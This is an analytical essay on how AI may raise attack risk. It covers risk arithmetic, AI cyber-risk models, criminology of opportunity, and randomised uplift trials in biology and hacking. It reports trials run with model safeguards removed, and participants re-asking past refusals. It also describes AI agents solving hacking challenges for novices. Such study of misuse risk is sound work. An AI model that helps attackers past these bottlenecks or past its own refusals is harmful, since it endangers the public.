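Wall's test is easy to apply to some uses of AI. Without AI, the fraudster who wanted help with a letter goes back to his translation site, so his crime is traditional. A gang that was sending a different letter to each of a million bank customers has to send them all the same one, and fewer people fall for it, so the fraud is a hybrid. Crimes against AI systems, such as corrupting the data used to train a model (an example from Campedelli), disappear. That last result is clear but not very informative, because these crimes require an AI system to attack.

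The cases that matter for the two tiers are harder, partly because it is unclear how much AI to imagine removing. There is only one internet, so Wall could imagine switching it off, but there are many AI models, and an attacker who loses one can often turn to another. An attack may therefore still be possible without any one model but impossible without AI.

The answer also depends on the attacker. Without AI, the amateur can't black out the city, but the intelligence service still can. Even for a single attacker, the answer depends on the time allowed. If specialists would need ten years to find a certain software flaw without AI, an attack that uses the flaw is impossible without AI for those ten years and possible after that.

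The test is also harder to apply to AI than to Wall's examples. Spammers need the internet when they send their spam, but an attacker may need AI only once, early on. If a model finds a zero-day and writes the program that exploits it, the attack could go ahead even if every AI model disappeared the next morning. Applying the test therefore means judging what would have happened if AI had never existed, which nobody can observe.

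The "hybrid" category is wide enough to include both a fraud that would shrink by a tenth without the technology and one that would shrink by 99.9%. *Conclusions* (2024), the last chapter of the book *Networked Crime*, addresses this by splitting Wall's test into scope, scale and severity. Scope is the yes-or-no question of whether the offence needs the technology at all, and only pure hacking, where computers are both the tool and the target, does. Since that category is fairly small, the chapter treats scale and severity as more significant. Both are matters of degree and have to be measured with numbers.

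### The arithmetic of a route

A script becomes a simple risk model once each step has a probability. For a route with five steps,

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each p is the chance of completing a step for an attacker who has completed all the steps before it. The expected harm over a year is then

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose the five probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.05, 0.7 and 0.6. Four of the steps succeed more often than not, but 19 out of 20 attackers who reach the third step fail there, which makes it the bottleneck. The product is about 0.015, so 200 attempts would produce about 3 successes. The table shows what different kinds of help would do.

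| What changes | Chance of success | Successes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.015 | 3 |
| Last step rises from 0.6 to 1 | 0.025 | 5 |
| Bottleneck rises from 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.030 | 6 |
| All steps except the bottleneck rise to 1 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Bottleneck rises from 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.15 | 30 |
| Bottleneck rises to 0.5 and all other steps to 1 | 0.5 | 100 |

Doubling the probability of any step doubles the result, but the bottleneck matters because it has the most room to improve. A step that works one time in twenty can improve twentyfold, while one that already works nine times out of ten can't get much better. Flawless help with the four other steps brings the total to only 10, a third of the total from raising the bottleneck's chance of success to one in two.

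The steps also interact. Perfecting every other step adds 7 successes when the bottleneck is at 0.05, but 70 when it is at 0.5. A developer might correctly find that a model's help with the easy steps does little harm today, but that finding could become badly wrong if somebody else's tool removes the bottleneck.

Now suppose the bottleneck had started at zero, so that nobody could complete the route. Raising it to 0.5 takes the total from 0 to 30 successes instead of from 3 to 30. As a ratio, the increase is infinite instead of tenfold, but the added harm is nearly the same. At $10 million of damage per success, AI adds about $300 million where the route was closed and about $270 million where it was already open. Sorting these cases into different tiers because one involves a new route would separate two risks that differ by a tenth.

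For attacks that people seldom try, an unbroken record of failure can't show whether a step was impossible or merely hard. If each attempt had a 1.5% chance of success, a series of 20 attempts would contain no success about three times in four, and a series of 200 would contain none about one time in twenty.

This comparison holds the number of attempts and the damage constant. That favors the infinite case in one way, since hardly anyone would make 200 attempts at something impossible. It may also understate the effect of a new route, because offenders who choose among routes may flock to one that has just opened, and a new kind of attack may do more damage each time since nobody has prepared for it. Those two possibilities are good reasons to worry about new routes, but they have to be argued for under the formula's terms for attempts and damage, because the jump from zero doesn't establish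 them.

If the later probabilities, 0.7 and 0.6, are taken from past attacks, they may be too high for people who need AI to pass the bottleneck. Those figures come from people who had already passed it and were probably experts. In the example, 144 attempts reach the bottleneck and about 7 get through. If AI raises the probability of passing it to 0.5, 72 get through, about 65 of which would have failed before. If these newcomers are only half as likely as the experts to succeed at each of the last two steps, about 10 attempts succeed in total, not 30. Help with one step therefore raises a novice's chance of success by less than the multiplication suggests, unless the AI also helps with the following steps.

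In the model, the attacker also gets only one try at each step. Someone who can try the bottleneck ten times, with an independent 5% chance each time, gets through about 40% of the time, which produces 24 successes. A tool that makes attempts cheap and hard to detect can therefore help almost as much as one that makes them more skilful. Attackers may also have other ways around the step, such as bribing an employee. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, includes fault trees among the classical techniques that modellers could adapt to AI. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back through its causes, joining them with "and" where all are necessary and with "or" where any one is enough. A simple chain has only "and", so it can't show alternatives such as Cornish's 32 ways of selling a stolen car.

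### Published risk models and their inputs

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot of them. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. The researchers propose tracking these requirements the way economists track inflation, using a "basket" of typical attacks and measuring what each one requires again as AI improves.

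The costs of a route's steps add up, whereas their probabilities of success multiply, but in both cases the bottleneck matters most. If five steps cost $10,000, $10,000, $500,000, $20,000 and $10,000, halving the expensive one saves $250,000, while making the other four free saves only $50,000. In the formula for expected harm, a lower cost mostly increases the number of attempts, because attackers can afford to try more often and people who could not afford to try at all can begin.

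The researchers chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, based on more than 12,000 recorded instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and on records of past breaches. They identified bottlenecks using timelines of real incidents and experts' estimates of the relative cost of each phase in historical cases, which they admit is subjective. They then tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges related to those bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and similar tasks but only about 6% of the time at exploiting flaws, and the researchers concluded that AI was mainly adding speed and scale. Far more capable models have appeared since early 2025, so the method is now of more interest than the scores.

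The method suits the amplification of existing routes much better than the opening of new ones. One criterion for choosing attacks was how often they occur in real incidents, and the experts estimated what the phases of past attacks cost. A route that nobody has used has no incidents or past costs, so it would be hard to include.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the research group SaferAI puts numbers on all the terms of the formula. Its nine models each cover one kind of attack and have four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through all the steps, and the damage per success. The researchers distinguish three kinds of uplift. AI can make an attack more likely to succeed, let attackers launch more attacks, or let them reach larger and better-defended victims.

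Past incidents and expert review supply the baseline. To estimate the values with AI, the researchers used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave ranges, and a computer repeatedly drew values from those ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible totals.

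In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. The pattern is plausible, but much of it rests on estimates from language models that the researchers had play the part of experts, with one person checking the answers for implausible values. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. On that scenario, the language models came close to the humans on probabilities but often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage.

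Once a model can solve every task in both sets, its test score cannot rise any higher, so the estimates based on that score can no longer distinguish the model from a stronger one.

An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), uses a similar chain but splits the chance of completing one step into the chance that the attacker has access to the necessary capability and the chance of success given access. This separates what a model can do from who can get it to help. In the worked example, suppose a model raises the chance of success at the bottleneck step to 0.5, but safeguards keep four attackers in five from using it. The average chance at that step is then 0.14, and 200 attempts lead to about 8 successes instead of 30.

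*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* advises modellers to consider scenarios that used to be impossible but that language models may now allow. Because these new routes have no past incidents, modellers have to estimate the number of attempts and the damage almost entirely by judgment.

Judgment is weakest for the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. SaferAI's human experts disagreed far more about these figures than about the chances of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a count of attackers has no such limit. Because the estimates are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. In the worked example, guessing 200 attempts when the true number is 1,000 makes the result five times too low, as does mistaking a bottleneck of 0.5 for one of 0.1.

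## Opportunity: whether easier attacks mean more attacks

Risk modellers know least about how many people will attack and how often, which are also the numbers that easier attacks might change most. An easier route adds attackers only if some of the people who use it would not otherwise have attacked. If they would all have attacked anyway by another route, AI may help them succeed more often, but it does not increase their number. Criminologists have debated this question about thieves and burglars since the 1970s, and they have unusually good evidence on it.

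### The claim that opportunity causes crime

Clarke and three colleagues first wrote about opportunity in 1976 but avoided saying that it causes crime, which Clarke later attributed to conceptual confusion and timidity. He did not make the claim outright until 1998. Felson and Clarke argued that opportunity is a necessary condition of crime and a broken home is not, since many offenders come from good families. This is true, but it doesn't show that more opportunity leads to more crime, because increasing a necessary condition doesn't always increase what depends on it.

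Their example of a badly run shop is more useful. A shop where stealing is easy tempts more people to steal and lets each thief steal more efficiently. An AI model that makes attacks easier could likewise add attackers or speed up existing ones.

Much of the evidence doesn't show whether opportunities cause more crime or only change where it happens. Clarke and his Home Office colleague Pat Mayhew found that, for the same time parked, thieves were 11 times as likely to take a car from a public car park as from the owner's driveway, and 225 times as likely as from the owner's garage. Clarke reads this as strong evidence that car parks cause theft. But the figures would be the same if thieves who were going to steal a car anyway chose to do it in car parks. A better test is to find an opportunity that disappeared for almost everyone, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, and count what people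 did instead. There are two well-known cases of this.

### Domestic gas in England and Wales

Most people think of suicide as deeply motivated, so it is an unlikely place to find an effect of opportunity. In 1958, half the suicides in England and Wales involved domestic gas, which was made from coal and contained a lot of poisonous carbon monoxide. To save money, the industry then switched to gas made from oil and later to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. The yearly figures in the table come from Felson and Clarke, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

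| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Gas suicides almost vanished, and on these figures total suicides fell by 26% between 1958 and 1977, a large drop. Clarke gives 35% for that period, but the same figures show that 35% is the fall from the 1963 peak to 1975.

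It is hard to doubt that the change in the gas caused the decline. Clarke reports that gas suicides fell year by year as the gas's carbon monoxide content fell. Kreitman (1976) found in *The coal gas story* that the decline occurred in every age and sex group, in Scotland as well as in England and Wales.

It is harder to tell how many people switched to another method. Between 1958 and 1977, suicides by other methods rose by 1,275, nearly half as much as gas suicides fell. But more than half of that rise had happened by 1963, when gas suicides were down by only 269, so substitution can't explain most of the early rise. Between 1963 and 1977, suicides by other methods rose by 590 and gas suicides fell by 2,360. Even if the loss of gas caused all 590 of those deaths, they would offset only a quarter of the fall in gas suicides.

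Some of the 590 probably had another cause. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicides by other methods from 1955 to 1980. But two series that both drift upwards will correlate whether or not they are connected, and Kreitman and Platt thought the link was probably largely indirect. Still, the total suicide rate fell in the 1960s while unemployment rose, contrary to earlier British experience and to the recent trend in other developed countries.

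The effect seemed smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands. In *Crime as Opportunity*, a later note on those countries, Clarke and Mayhew concluded that other methods had become more common at the same time for unrelated reasons, which hid the benefit. That may be right, but a defender of the theory would say the same if people had simply switched methods, and national totals can't show whether they did because they don't follow individuals.

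The gas figures show that even people with a strong motive do not always find another way. According to Felson and Clarke, this is because the alternatives demanded more preparation or resolve. The parallel with attackers is limited, though, because a suicidal crisis may pass within hours or days, while someone planning an attack can spend months looking for a substitute.

### Motorcycle helmets in West Germany

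*Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) examines a much less serious act, motorcycle theft, and a much smaller obstacle to it, the need for a helmet. West Germany required helmets on faster motorcycles from January 1976 and on slower ones from July 1978, but without penalties, and neither rule affected theft. In August 1980 it introduced on-the-spot fines. After that, someone who stole a motorcycle on impulse was conspicuous because he had to ride away without a helmet.

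| Thefts in West Germany | Motorcycles | Cars | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 153,153 | 64,131 | 358,865 |
| 1982 | 134,735 | 78,543 | 453,850 |
| 1986 | 54,208 | 70,245 | 301,890 |

By 1986 there were about 99,000 fewer motorcycle thefts a year, a fall of 65%. Car thefts had risen by only about 6,000, and bicycle thefts had fallen. Mayhew and colleagues considered other explanations for the fall in motorcycle thefts. There were fewer teenagers, but that should have reduced other thefts too, and those rose by 21%. Wider ownership could have left fewer people needing to steal a motorcycle, but registrations did not grow after 1980.

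By 1982, motorcycle thefts had dropped by 18,000 and car thefts had risen by 14,000, so some thieves may have switched to cars at first. But car thefts then fell back while motorcycle thefts dropped by another 80,000, so any switch was mostly temporary. Motorcycle thefts declined gradually, which Mayhew and colleagues attribute to stricter enforcement and growing awareness of the law. A sudden drop would have been stronger evidence of the law's effect, since other slow changes could have contributed to a gradual one.

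But the same thing happened elsewhere, which makes coincidence unlikely. Motorcycle thefts in London fell by 24% in the year after Britain's helmet law took effect in 1973. In the Netherlands, the share of people who reported a motorcycle theft in a national survey dropped from 10.0% to 6.4% around the introduction of a similar law. *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India* (Natarajan and Clarke, 1994) found fewer thefts there too.

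The police figures did not record motives, so the study can't show directly which thieves stopped. Mayhew and colleagues assumed that people who stole for profit, or wanted a motorcycle to keep, would plan ahead and bring a helmet, and that only joyriders and people who wanted a quick ride home would give up. If they were right, casual thieves must have committed most of the thefts, because the fall was so large.

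### Adding opportunities instead of removing them

Both cases involved removing an opportunity, whereas AI adds one. Felson and Clarke think it is obvious that if removing an opportunity reduces crime, providing one must increase it. That is a reasonable presumption, but the two effects need not be equally strong. People notice at once when they lose a familiar opportunity, but a new one has no effect until somebody discovers it and thinks of using it.

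The evidence that added opportunities lead to more crime is less clear. Felson and Clarke describe how new products become targets for theft. Thieves ignored early video recorders, which were awkward and had few films to play. They began stealing them when the recorders became lighter, cheaper and easier to use. But by then more people also wanted one, so the reward had grown along with the opportunity. Mobile phones made "cloning" possible, in which a fraudster copies a phone's identity so that its owner pays for the fraudster's calls. According to Clarke, cloning cost as much as $800 million in the United States in 1996, its worst year. Some of those fraudsters might otherwise have committed another kind of fraud, and a loss figure can't show how many.

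The gun may be the closest precedent for AI, because it is also a tool that attackers use. Clarke and Mayhew found that the homicide rate in the mid-1980s was eight times as high in the United States as in England and Wales, although rates of most other crimes differed little. They attributed the gap to gun ownership, particularly of handguns. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the gas figures. But it concerns people who already meant serious harm, and it suggests that easier means can lead to more deaths even when there are no more quarrels.

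### What decides who takes up an offence

*Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) developed the concept of "choice-structuring properties", the features of an offence that make it attractive or possible for some people and not others. For theft, the main ones listed by Mayhew and colleagues include the number of targets and how easy they are to reach, the skill, planning and time required, the likely reward, the physical danger, the need for violence, and the risk and severity of punishment. Offences with similar profiles can replace each other. In Mayhew and colleagues' example, a stockbroker who can no longer profit from insider trading might try another kind of fraud but is unlikely to start mugging people.

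The skill an attack requires seems to greatly affect how common it is. Felson and Clarke describe two kinds of fake coin, or slug, that people used in ticket machines on the London Underground. Any schoolboy could make a fake 50p, and at the peak the machines received nearly 95,000 of them a month. A fake pound coin was worth twice as much but took metalworking skill and equipment to make, and the machines never received as many as 3,500 in a month. The easier slug was therefore at least 27 times as common at its peak. The two slugs turned up at different stations, so skill may not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains most of it.

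AI changes some of these properties more than others. A model that can write attack software reduces the skill and time an attacker needs. It may also reduce his risk, because he no longer has to recruit an accomplice who might inform on him. But it doesn't strengthen his motive, whether that is hatred or money. AI should therefore add many attackers where lack of skill was stopping willing people, and few where not many people wanted to attack.

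### The attacker's resources

Ekblom and Tilley (2000) argue in *Going equipped* that opportunity depends on the offender as well as the setting, because offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the resources for it. A thief who can't drive, for example, can't drive off in an unlocked car. Ekblom and Tilley therefore argue that prevention has to consider who has those resources and how technology spreads them.

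AI changes the setting too, for instance when a company connects a chatbot to its customer records and gives attackers a new target. But on the routes that OpenAI's tiers cover, AI mainly changes the attacker's resources. An amateur who gains access to a capable model can do more to the electricity company's network, even though the network itself hasn't changed. Newman and Clarke write in *Policing Terrorism*, a guide for police chiefs from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, that any hard target can become a soft one if the attacker obtains the tool needed to overcome its defences.

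The German helmet fines reduced motorcycle theft because impulsive thieves lacked helmets. A widely available AI model does the opposite by supplying a missing resource, like giving a helmet to every young man in the country. Most would still steal nothing, and the thefts that returned would mainly be impulsive ones, since thieves who planned ahead already had helmets.

This can be put as a formula for the number of people who use a route:

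attackers = people able to use it × share who want to attack × share of those who would choose this route.

Suppose 10,000 people have the skills for a certain attack, one person in a million wants to cause that kind of harm, and one in ten of those would choose this route. The expected number of attackers is 0.001, so there will almost certainly be none. If AI extends the ability to 10 million people, the expected number rises to 1, even though no one has become more willing to attack. The true increase could be quite different from a thousandfold, because this calculation assumes that skilled people are as likely as unskilled people to want to attack, and it leaves out those who would have acquired the skill anyway or hired someone who had it.

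A newly capable attacker compares the AI-assisted route with his other options, including those that need no AI. Even if AI makes a route far easier, he may not take it, because it can still be harder than buying a gun.

### Attackers who want to kill many people

People who want to kill thousands are few, committed and prepared to plan for months. Mayhew and colleagues expected that the helmet fines would not stop thieves who planned ahead, so by their reasoning a change in difficulty should matter least to these attackers.

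Roach, Ekblom and Flynn (2005), in *The conjunction of terrorist opportunity*, adapt a framework for crime opportunities to terrorism, but give special weight to a terrorist organisation's strategic aims and history. Such an organisation has reasons to continue that a joyrider lacks, and it adapts as society tries to stop it. For the attackers of the World Trade Center in New York, difficulty changed the method and the date but not the decision to attack. Newman and Clarke recount in *Policing Terrorism* that when it became clear that a truck bomb could not destroy the towers, the terrorists kept the target and devised a far more demanding method. They suggest that the towers' symbolic importance and the time already spent on reconnaissance explain this, though they say they can only speculate.

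Even committed attackers have limited time, money and people, and a failed attack may expose them. *Policing Terrorism* stresses practical constraints such as how far the target is from the group's base and how easily attackers can reach it. In *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006), Clarke and Newman recommend reducing terrorists' opportunities partly by controlling the tools and weapons they use. Such controls would be pointless if determined people could always get an equally good substitute.

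Terrorists' usual choice of weapon supports this view, because it suggests that even committed attackers care about convenience. An article in *Small Wars Journal* says that small arms and light weapons are still their main tools, and that plots which depend on networks of specialists are expensive and hard to sustain under pressure from counter-terrorism forces. A handbook chapter, *Prevention of the Procurement of Arms and Explosives by Terrorist Groups*, attributes the popularity of firearms to their wide availability and their effectiveness at short range. It also mentions that the Kalashnikov rifle is cheap and simple.

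AI's effect on terrorists' choice of weapon depends on why they prefer guns. If they use guns because they can't get deadlier weapons, a model that helps them get one could change their choice. If they use guns because guns are reliable and do enough damage for their purposes, an easier biological route would attract few of them. Each explanation is probably true of some groups. A gunman who wants to kill a particular politician, or to get on the evening news, gains nothing from an epidemic. But a group that wants to kill tens of thousands of people can't do so with rifles, so easy access to rifles gives it no reason to stop seeking a deadlier weapon.

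### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known group of that kind is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, it turned to violence after failing to gain influence in elections in 1989, and set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, starting with biological weapons. Its first releases, around Tokyo and near American bases, were harmless and nobody noticed them. By 1992 it was working on anthrax, and in 1993 it released some over a neighbourhood. Pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people were hurt.

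The cult was more successful with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, writes that the cult failed to make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation. He concludes that such attacks may be much harder than many people had alleged. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult, thought the bottleneck, in the last section's sense, was a lack of practical experience. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that biology needs a "hands-on feel", whereas trained people can do chemistry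 by following instructions.

Aum's history supports both sides of the argument about committed attackers. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult from trying. But difficulty did affect what it achieved. Its deadliest attack used the type of weapon that was easier for it to make, and difficulty may have kept the death toll far below what it wanted. An easier biological route would have improved Aum's chance of succeeding, but would not have added an attacker, because Aum was already trying.

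Aum Shinrikyo is only one cult, so its case can't support a general law, and NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes how few cases there are to analyse. Successes and near-successes also attract more attention than abandoned plans. If ten other groups looked into biological weapons in the 1990s and gave up after a week because the work seemed too hard, hardly anyone would know about them, even though they would be the best evidence that opportunity matters to such groups.

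### Whom an easier route adds, and whom it speeds up

An easier route should add the most attackers where the motive is common but weak. Many people would commit a small fraud or break into an acquaintance's account if it took an evening and felt safe, but would not spend a year learning how. Like the casual motorcycle thieves, they should also be the easiest to discourage with a modest obstacle.

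A second source of new attackers is people with a strong motive but few resources, such as a man with a violent grudge but no laboratory or accomplices. An easier route adds an attack if he would otherwise have done nothing. If he would have used a knife or a car, the number of attacks stays the same, but his may be far worse. There are few such people, and any estimate of how many would choose an AI-assisted route is largely a guess. But even a handful would matter for the severe harms in OpenAI's two tiers.

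AI will mostly help skilled organisations that already carry out attacks to work faster. A ransomware gang that is short of skilled staff can hit more companies in a month, so attacks increase even without new attackers. A state intelligence service may hold back for fear of retaliation, in which case making its work easier has less effect on the number of attacks.

For a group like Aum, which keeps trying after it fails, AI help has its greatest effect on the chance of success. If each attempt has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is roughly 10%. If help with the bottleneck raises the chance per attempt to 50%, the chance of at least one success in five rises to 97%.

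## Amplification: evidence that AI strengthens known routes

If AI strengthens known routes, people who attempt them with AI should succeed more often, finish sooner or reach more targets than they would without it. Randomised trials can test this directly. Records of real attacks also provide evidence, but they can't show what the same attackers would have done without AI.

### Written plans and computer tasks in biology

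The first sizeable biology trials date from early 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest, because the models they tested are several generations old. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on questions about creating biological threats. All of them could use the internet, and some also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND asked small teams to plan biological attacks with or without a language model and also found no significant difference. RAND's participants used public models, which sometimes refused to help, while OpenAI supplied a research version with weaker safeguards.

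Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a later trial with a different result. Participants spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a hypothetical biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans on the key steps of the process. Participants with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

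Anthropic did not report in the post how many people took part, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference was luck. It calls such trials imperfect proxies for real attempts, which also require materials, practical skill and persistence. (In a 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates also planned better with the model than without it, though none of their plans was fully viable.)

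*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of hard biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. "In silico" means on a computer, so the tasks involved no laboratory work. Participants could use the ordinary internet, and in the AI condition they could also consult several of the best models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

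Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, which compare successes with failures. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which is an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its starting level, which is still a large increase.

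The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| A coding task from ABC-Bench | 0.167 | 0.778 | no figure |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | no figure |

Novices with AI beat the experts on the first two tests, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did. The novice results in those two rows also come from ten people, who alternated between working with AI and without it on the written tests. Alternating controls for differences in ability between people, but ten is a very small sample. Only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, who did the coding and other long tasks, were randomly assigned to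 work with or without AI.

AI did not improve participants' performance on Long-Form Virology. The researchers suspect this is because they gave every participant the published paper on which the task was based, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding information. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the explanation is uncertain.

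On most tests with data for both, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who used AI. The novices evidently did not get the full benefit of the models' ability.

### The same kind of help in a laboratory

Much more of a model's help can be lost when people try to apply its answers in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of novices doing physical laboratory work. The research group Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

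Of the 153 participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The main test was whether a participant could complete all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

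The trial does not rule out that AI made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

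Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but it makes a fivefold or tenfold effect unlikely for these novices and these models.

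Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but they did not finish the whole sequence more often. We would expect this if AI helps with the easier steps but not with the bottleneck. Far fewer people than expected assembled the DNA or produced the virus, and for DNA assembly the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

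A better plan on paper may not lead to better laboratory work, for several reasons. A grader can give credit for a plan that is nearly right, but an experiment may fail because of one wrong ingredient. A novice often can't tell that an answer is wrong, or what to ask next. Some of the work also depends on tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it let them watch somebody do the work.

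But tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on it, and more than half of the participants without AI managed that task, many more than the researchers had expected. Similarly, in a small Anthropic pilot in 2024, all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory procedures, and AI made no visible difference. In Active Site's trial, choosing the right DNA fragments and materials seems to have been at least as great an obstacle as a lack of hands-on experience, which Richard Danzig thought was the reason Aum Shinrikyo had failed.

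The trial was easier than a real attempt in that the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody had to acquire materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in that participants had only eight weeks and could not study the subject outside their sessions. Two in five of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined attacker could take a year and learn to use AI properly.

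In a commentary published by METR, a group that tests AI systems, one of the trial's senior researchers thinks it is still unknown whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real effect (METR, 2026). The trials are also slow: a team of four spent more than a year on this one, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. By the time it was published in February 2026, the models it had tested were no longer the best available.

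A larger measured gain would not mean an equally large increase in danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked subject experts and people with strong forecasting records what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely in that case. This makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles, or if some people who gain the skill have no wish to use it. It is only a forecast, though, and the same groups had expected AI to do considerably better in the original trial than it did.

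### Trials of hacking

Hacking happens on a computer, so people can act on AI advice more directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 participants three attack chains to complete from start to finish on practice systems. Half had AI models from 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

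Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the estimated gains in completion were not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed.

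Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or motivation to keep going, rather than a steady advantage throughout. If real attackers respond the same way, AI may do more to increase the number of people who try than each person's chance of finishing, which could add many failed attacks. The models' safeguards also had some effect, since half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times.

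A much larger comparison found that skilled teams gained more. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not in a three-day hacking contest. Experienced teams became considerably more productive with AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others in other ways. The tools also differed from those in RAND's study, where participants used AI mainly as a chatbot. An agent carries out the steps itself, and a weaker team may not notice its mistakes.

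By the spring of 2026, agents needed much less supervision. RAND's researchers repeated their challenges with Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions required no real knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only when a program got stuck. The human participants had been given eight hours, and almost none had solved the harder challenges.

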